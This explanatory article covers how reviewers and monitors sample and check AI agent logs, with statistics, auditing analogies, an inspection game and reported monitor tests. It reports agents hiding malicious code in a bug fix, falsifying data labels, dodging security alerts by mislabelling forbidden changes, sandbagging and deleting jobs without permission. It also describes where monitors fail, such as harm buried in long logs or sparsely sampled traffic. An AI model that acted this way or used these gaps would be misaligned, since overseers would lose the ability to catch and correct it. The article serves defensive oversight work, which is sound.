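How the reviewer divides the reading among groups matters more when some groups are tiny. Choi and colleagues tested this on a model's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in estimating accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when larger groups got more. The confidence scores only sorted answers into groups, so they didn't need to be accurate. A monitor's suspicion score can sort agent steps in the same way, even if it is badly calibrated.

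When some inclusion probabilities are very small, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the resulting large weights can make it swing widely. This can happen when a reviewer concentrates on the places where errors occurred before. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated records whose errors had moved without any visible change. With about 100 audits, sampling based on past errors gave estimates with a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. The case was designed to be hard, but an agent's errors may well move after a model update, so every group should keep a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

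The interval is also misleading if the reviewer checks it every few steps and stops once it looks good. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated reviewers who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. With a method designed for repeated checks, that figure rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider. Alternatively, a reviewer can fix the sample size beforehand.

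None of these intervals account for errors the reviewer looked at but failed to recognise. If the reviewer recognises 60% of errors in every group and never objects to a correct step, an estimate of 2.9% implies a true rate of about 4.9%.

### How financial auditors do it

Auditors face a similar choice when they check a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States, and its *AS 1105* lets auditors test all the items, select specific ones, or draw a sample. Testing everything suits a small number of large items, or a check that software can run on the whole set. Specific items include those that are suspicious, unusual or particularly prone to risk, and those with a history of error. Auditors may not project the results from these items to the rest of the accounts.

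To combine the methods under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor examines every item for which the risk of relying on a sample is unacceptable, then samples from the rest. In its example, the auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor divides this by the sampled fraction, 0.05, to get a projected overstatement of $60,000, then adds any misstatements from the items tested in full. The 8,000-step example uses the same arithmetic, with wrong steps in place of dollars.

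PCAOB also gives the example of an auditor who will tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items. The risk that the true rate is higher may then be acceptably low. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 4.6% of the time. But if the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, the chance of finding none rises to 22%, so finding no errors is much less reassuring.

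Several other auditing rules carry over to agent logs:

- Sampling recorded items can't reveal missing ones. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor might start from shipping documents, much as a reviewer starts from the task to find skipped work.
- Neighbouring items tend to be alike. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), which conforms to the international standard, warns that a block of them is rarely a valid basis for conclusions about the whole.
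- Taking every fiftieth item is risky if the records repeat in a pattern. An agent that runs its tests every ten steps could give a reviewer a sample made up entirely of test runs.
- An auditor needs a high degree of certainty before dismissing an error as a one-off. A reviewer may be tempted to do this with a strange mistake, especially if it carries a weight of 50.

XRB also allows auditors to give larger items a greater chance of selection. A reviewer could do this with an agent's purchases by drawing individual dollars at random and opening the purchase that contains each one. A $10,000 purchase would be 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 purchase. Weighting by size is harder for code edits or research decisions, which have no obvious price.

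PCAOB multiplies risks to work out how likely a sample may be to miss an error. Suppose an error is certain to arise, existing safeguards miss it half the time, and other checks miss it 30% of the time. The overall risk stays at 5% if the sample's chance of missing the error is at most 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. This calculation assumes the checks fail independently, so the sample would have to be more reliable if a monitor tends to miss the same errors as the agent.

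### Using the monitor's opinion of every step

A monitor's recall and false-alarm rate can change from one agent to another, so correcting its flag rate with previously measured values can give a wrong estimate, even if it reads all 8,000 steps. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third but only 18% to 48% among the longest third, so an agent that produces longer runs would look worse than it is.

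In a simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates left one agent's success rate wrong by almost 25 percentage points. The corrected scores ranked the agents in the wrong order in all 250 repetitions. Adding a random human audit kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 percentage points.

The audit method starts with the monitor's prediction for each step and uses the human labels to correct it:

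estimate = (1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)],

where *mᵢ* is the monitor's predicted chance that step *i* is wrong, and *Rᵢ* is 1 if a person read the step and 0 otherwise. If the monitor predicts badly, the corrections are large and the estimate is less precise, but it is still right on average.

Kim calculates that if the model's ratings explain a share *R*² of the variation in human ratings, using them can reduce the number of human reviews needed by at most that share. With an *R*² of 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews are as precise as 200 without the model. With an *R*² of 0.1, the reduction is at most 10%.

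In the 8,000-step example, flagged steps are ten times as likely to be wrong as ordinary ones, so the flags are very useful for finding errors. But they can save almost no reading for someone estimating the error rate, because a step's group explains only about 5% of the variation in whether it is wrong. Choi and colleagues found something similar when models judged other models' exam answers. Measuring a judge's error rates and correcting for them needed fewer human labels than plain random checking for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on one benchmark and for none on the other.

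### More runs or more steps per run

The interval of 1.4% to 6.5% describes only those 8,000 steps. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent wants to know about future runs, so the number of runs matters too.

Steps from the same run share a task and a history, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same run and the reviewer reads *m* scattered steps per run, the variance of the estimated error rate is about

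1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if every step came from a different run. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, about 45% of the software engineering and computer-use runs contained all the wrong steps. If errors were equally common in all of those runs, ρ would be about 0.06 at the software engineering error rate, and differences between flawed runs would make it higher.

At that value, 300 steps from 15 runs give about as much information as 140 independent steps, and 300 steps from 60 runs give about as much as 240. Even reading all 8,000 steps of the 40 runs would leave a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in the estimate of the agent's long-run error rate.

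Opening a new run takes extra time because the reviewer has to learn the task before judging any step. The most efficient number of steps per run is √((*c*/*s*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where *c* is the time to understand a run and *s* is the time to check a step. With 20 minutes per run and 5 minutes per step, this gives about eight steps. A reviewer looking for the cause of one failure should ignore this formula and stay with the failed run.

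The runs should also come from different tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by project cut this to 3.5%.

### How AI evaluators choose what to read

The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues recommends sampling whole transcripts both randomly and strategically. Strategic samples include runs that came close to a step limit, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. Reading just the start and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more of them. The guide also recommends sampling rare but important cases more heavily, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. Reviewers who do this need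 to record the selection rates so that they can weight those cases back down.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took a partly similar approach to 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Its staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused to do the work. They then used software to search for signs of refusal and estimate how common it was. One model had refused in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score partly reflected refusals.

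That order works well for problems that leave a recognisable phrase or pattern, but many errors don't. UK AISI says one way to improve its own study would be to use a sampling procedure that puts statistical bounds on how common a feature is. A weighted random sample would provide such bounds.

### Ranking the checks

When the aim is to prevent losses, a reviewer can rank the possible checks by

(chance of error × loss averted × chance of recognition) ÷ minutes.

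The figures below are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Check | Chance of error | Loss averted | Chance of recognition | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action, with its history | 6% | $2,000 | 60% | 10 | $7.20 |
| Flagged step, with its neighbours | 20% | $200 | 60% | 5 | $4.80 |
| Final artifact, compared with the task | 30% | $300 | 50% | 15 | $3.00 |
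| Random step, with its neighbours | 2% | $200 | 40% | 5 | $0.32 |

"Loss averted" covers only what someone can still prevent. The $2,000 figure applies only if the reviewer sees the irreversible action before it takes effect. By the next morning, perhaps only $200 would be recoverable, and the value of the check would fall to $0.72 per minute, below the values for the flagged step and the final artifact.

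The ranking also changes as the reviewer reads, so it makes sense to update it after each finding. A check adds nothing if an earlier one would have exposed the same error, while a contradiction in a tool output makes the plan behind it more suspicious. Rough guesses of each check's value are usually good enough, because the values can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Random steps come last in this ranking, so a reviewer who followed it strictly would never check them. But for ordinary steps, a random sample is the only sound way to estimate the chances of error in the table. A reviewer should therefore set aside some time for random steps before ranking the rest, and more when less is known about the agent, such as after a change of model, harness or type of task.

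The random steps can also help the reviewer decide when to stop. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sets the goal of keeping missed errors below a chosen level while reviewing as few decisions as possible. In the 8,000-step example, the reviewer found 27 of an estimated 235 wrong steps, which leaves about 208, or 2.6% of all steps. If most of those are harmless slips that the agent later repaired, the reviewer can reasonably stop. If the three wrong steps found among the ordinary ones include a fabricated result, the 7,386 unread steps may contain dozens more like it.

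## Deliberate sabotage and the choice of where to look

Unread steps are more worrying if the agent might be a *saboteur*, meaning an agent that deliberately does harm while appearing to do its job. Honest mistakes occur partly at random, but a saboteur can wait for the step where it can do the most damage or is least likely to be checked.

Data on honest mistakes can mislead a reviewer who is looking for sabotage. In command-line runs, for example, honest mistakes often come early, but an agent that predicts reviewers will read the opening can behave well there and sabotage the work later. Honest mistakes also tend to leave signs, such as failed commands or a product that doesn't work. A sabotaged product may pass every test, so the reviewer has no symptom to trace.

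In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using models with internet access and their usual safeguards off. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of those runs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about that report. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project as part of a genuine bug fix. It may only have been trying to solve the challenge, but it disguised what it was doing. A reviewer who checked only that the bug was fixed could have approved the change.

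Sabotage can also be very rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a random sample of 100 runs would include at least one run with falsified labels about 16% of the time.

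Most tests of monitors use *planted sabotage*. Researchers tell an agent to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside its normal one, or they write a transcript in which an agent does so. These tests measure how often a monitor catches the planted harm, but not how often agents would attempt it unprompted.

### A small inspection game

A simple game shows how to spread checks when a saboteur chooses where to do harm. Suppose it can act at one of three steps, causing 10 units of damage at A, 5 at B, or 1 at C. The reviewer has time to check one step. Assume that a check always catches the harm in time to prevent it.

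If harm at a step costs *v* and the reviewer checks that step with probability *p*, the expected loss from an attack there is

v × (1 − p).

The saboteur knows how likely the reviewer is to check each step but not which step the reviewer will pick, so it attacks where the expected loss is highest. The reviewer tries to set the probabilities to make that highest expected loss as low as possible.

| Chance of checking A, B and C | Expected loss at A | At B | At C | Worst case |
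|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/3 each | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to harm (10/16, 5/16, 1/16) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

The last rule is the best possible. If the reviewer checks A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and 5*p* from an attack on B. These are equal at *p* = 2/3. Checking either step more often would mean checking the other less, which would raise the expected loss there. An attack on C causes a loss of at most 1, so it is better to use every check on A or B.

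A reviewer could follow this rule by rolling a die and checking A on a 1 to 4 and B on a 5 or 6, as long as the agent can't learn the result before it acts. Always checking A, where the most harm could occur, leaves B unchecked. Choosing all three steps equally often is unpredictable but does even worse, because it ignores how much harm each step could cause.

Counts of past attacks can also mislead reviewers in this game. A saboteur playing its best strategy attacks A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time. A reviewer who saw twice as many attacks at B and moved checks from A to B would increase the expected loss at A.

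With time for two checks, the best probabilities are 92% for A, 85% for B and 23% for C, and the worst expected loss falls to 0.77. Step C now needs some checks because the expected losses at A and B have fallen below 1. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with more time should check minor steps more often.

The best rule depends on the assumption that a check always catches the harm. The less reliable the check, the more often the reviewer should use it on the most harmful step. If the reviewer recognises the harm 75% of the time, the best rule for a single check is to choose A with probability 78%, and the worst expected loss rises to 4.17. At 50%, the reviewer should always choose A, and the worst expected loss is 5.

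The check also has to come in time, so if the harm at A is irreversible, A needs approval beforehand.

Real sabotage may span several steps. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses several sets of transcripts in which agents secretly work against their instructions. In one set, which has more open-ended tasks, the scheming more often spans several steps. That gives the reviewer more chances to open a relevant step, but each one may look harmless on its own.

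### Reading the reasoning or the actions

In 2025, the evidence favored reading an agent's reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, looked for coding agents that gamed their tests. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This worked even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the agent, o3-mini. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reached the same general conclusion about newer reasoning models.

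By September 2026, the evidence was more mixed. OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor on GPT-6 Astra. All three received the agent's inputs. The first also received its reasoning, the second its actions and their results, and the third all of these. When the agent wasn't told to evade monitoring, the monitors with its reasoning still did substantially better than those without it. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes nearly empty.

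The ranking changed when OpenAI told Astra to complete a coding task and also carry out a secret one, such as disabling monitoring or deploying an unapproved model. The test began with partly finished coding sessions by OpenAI employees, rebuilt in an isolated copy of the company's systems. OpenAI removed the secret instruction from the log before the monitor read it, and software checked whether the sabotage had worked.

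Monitors given Astra's actions caught significantly more of this sabotage than monitors given only its reasoning. Astra almost never evaded a monitor that was built for this test and given the full trajectory. That monitor was designed to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so the result shows that the log contained evidence of the sabotage, but a busy reviewer might still have missed it.

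A likely explanation is that a saboteur can leave its plan out of its written reasoning but still has to act to do harm. Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with arbitrary instructions, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

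A reviewer can catch many kinds of severe harm, such as highly destructive commands, from an agent's actions alone. Actions are much weaker evidence of *sandbagging*, where an agent deliberately does poor work, because a bad experiment looks the same whether or not the agent meant it to be bad. A reviewer who suspects sandbagging should also read the agent's reasoning, but shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof of an honest mistake.

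### Long logs and the position of the harm

Anthropic published detection rates for two of its monitors in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor reads only what the agent has just written, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the log up to that point. Several of the tests came from SHADE-Arena, which gives agents a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one.

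| Planted cases | What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, chosen for stealth | Reasoning only | 96% |
| Invented reasoning by a misaligned agent | One piece of reasoning | 72% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent not using extended reasoning | The log | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent using extended reasoning | The log, with the reasoning | 97% |
| A hard set of 20 transcripts | The log | 87% |
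| The same set, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | The log | 63% |
| The same set, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | The log | 32% |

The monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of ordinary internal traffic, respectively. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so these figures are close to false-alarm rates. The SHADE-Arena results suggest a monitor can catch most planted sabotage from either view. They don't show which view is better, because the transcripts and the monitors differ between rows.

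The last three rows come closest to showing how detection varies by position. The harmful material is the same in each, but the monitor's detection rate falls by almost two thirds when the harm is in the middle of a very long log. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the test used only 20 transcripts, each judged three times. Length mattered less on Anthropic's internal test set, where the monitor flagged 87% of cases whether 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens came first.

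Anthropic says the 32% figure is less relevant to its own system, which calls the monitor many times during a single run. Recent actions are then near the end of what the monitor reads. This is a good reason to have a monitor read a long log as it grows, or in overlapping segments, instead of once at the end. Segments can miss harm that builds up slowly, because the monitor needs the earlier steps to recognise it.

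None of these tests planted the same sabotage at different points in a run and compared what reviewers found when they checked plans, irreversible actions or random steps. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures only whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, not where in the run it occurs. The case for weighting checks by possible harm therefore rests more on the logic of the inspection game than on measurements.

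### Whether the flag comes at the right point

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measures where in a transcript a monitor first raises a flag. The benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts, including harmful runs, harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses. The harm comes from someone who misuses the agent, not from an agent with its own aims. In some harmful runs, a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent follows instructions planted in a tool output.

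Each harmful run has a *harm window* that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and passes on stolen data at message 68. A flag is well timed if it comes from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late.

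The table shows results for one monitor model, Gemma 4, when it is allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. Each percentage is a share of the harmful runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: flagged | First flag in window | Planted instructions: flagged | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The log so far, for the intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | Not achievable | – |
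| The log so far, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages quoted from the log so far | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On runs with planted instructions, the monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged 63% of the harmless ones even at its strictest setting, so it couldn't meet the 10% limit. In those harmless runs, the agent had received the same kind of malicious text but refused to follow it. Telling the monitor to judge the agent's action largely solved this problem, with almost no loss on split requests.

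Reading more of the log also helped. Both monitors that judged the agent's action used the same 10% limit, but the one with the full log flagged about 16 percentage points more of the split-request attacks. A monitor given only selected passages did about as well as one given the full log, so a good selection may save a human reviewer time too.

With split requests, almost all the badly timed flags came before the harm window, often on preparatory steps. Counting flags up to four messages early as well timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. Someone following up such a flag should therefore read the messages after it as well as those before it.

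These figures are somewhat optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose the flagging threshold on the same runs they used for scoring. Setting it on separate runs lowered the share of well-timed flags for split requests by about 12 points on average. Gemma 4 also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tool outputs. AI models labelled where the harm began, and on 40 runs labelled twice, the two labels matched exactly 67.5% of the time.

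Refusals also caused many false alarms. When an agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of those runs for most of the models tested. A reviewer who opens a flagged run should first check whether the agent took the harmful action or only discussed it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic review their own agents

AI companies let agents work on their own code and experiments, where sabotage could do serious damage. To watch for it, OpenAI and Anthropic use *offline monitoring*, in which an AI model reviews actions after the agent has taken them and passes suspicious cases to people.

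OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company monitors full trajectories, including the agent's reasoning, when it uses Astra internally. According to OpenAI's system card, the monitoring covers all traffic in which Astra uses tools, including training and evaluations. The monitor rates each problem's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to and probably not expect, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 means the action seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has never seen Astra reach severity 4 outside artificial tests and false alarms.

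Severity ratings keep the number of urgent cases manageable. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, and the monitor gave 34 of them a severity of 3 or higher. It rated about 7,400 others (13.6%) at severity 1 or 2. A person could read the 34 cases in full but not the 7,400, so sabotage that gets a low rating may still escape notice.

OpenAI saw a related problem in its sabotage test. Its working monitoring system also assigns priorities to issues, and only the highest priority immediately alerts the security team. Astra sometimes avoided triggering that alert. In one case, it described a forbidden change as a permitted test and did real work alongside it. A specialised monitor with the full log didn't rate the action as suspicious enough to flag.

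Anthropic samples some traffic much more heavily than the rest. ai.rud.is gives these rates from the August report:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | The agent's latest output | All |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | The agent's latest output | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses | The log and the latest output | 25% |
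| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | The log and the latest output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The log and the latest output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If a run contains ten consequential tool calls and the system samples each independently at the 25% rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them, along with the log up to that point. At 0.2%, it has only an 18% chance of reading any exchange in a run of 100.

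These rates are higher for actions that could do more harm, as under the best rule in the inspection game. But how well they work depends on how well the company guesses where harm will occur. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating were all in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Another incident was not monitored at all. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent's sub-agents ran without permission checks, and one deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

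Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents. Its earlier monitoring did not cover evaluations, for which it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. Old records can also be searched, but this can mean scanning a very large number of transcripts. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the scale of a later search for models that had reached the open internet.

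Anthropic also argues that sampling can work because a saboteur would probably attack more than once. Suppose a model attacks independently with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities. Its chance of attacking exactly once is highest at *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

For large *n*, this is about 37%, so in the other 63% of cases the model attacks either never or at least twice. In more than half of those cases, it never attacks. If it does attack, the chance of a second attack is only about 42%. A model that attacks more readily would give a monitor more chances to catch it, while a patient one might attack only once.

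### What reaches a human reviewer

A monitor's detection rate is only one part of the chance that somebody discovers sabotage. The monitor has to receive the relevant part of the log and flag it, later filters have to keep the flag, and a person has to recognise the harm. If these succeed 50%, 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, respectively, people discover 27% of attacks, even though the monitor's own detection rate is 90%. (These figures are invented.)

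*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises both companies on this point, arguing that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of their monitoring from what the companies have published. Anthropic reports how often monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person at the end of the process. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

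The criticism of Anthropic needs a small qualification because its April update describes a test of one monitor's filters. Anthropic planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, and the filters, which run after the monitor and discard 95% of its flags, kept four. With so few cases, the true share they keep could be between about 28% and 99%. Anthropic didn't run the same test for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases they lose.

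The filters have also screened out real incidents. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filters prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

People may also reject a correct flag. Anthropic's August post describes this in a different setting, where automated monitors looked for flaws in the environments used to train models. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

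GovAI recommends that companies:

- report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- report what share of planted attacks reach human review
- report what share of those the reviewers escalate
- report how long it takes to detect an attack
- make planted attacks resemble the ones a real saboteur might attempt

In an exercise with METR, Anthropic's monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks written by a model, but almost none that used the best human-devised strategy. A company that keeps reusing the same planted attacks could report a steady detection rate while missing a new kind of attack entirely.
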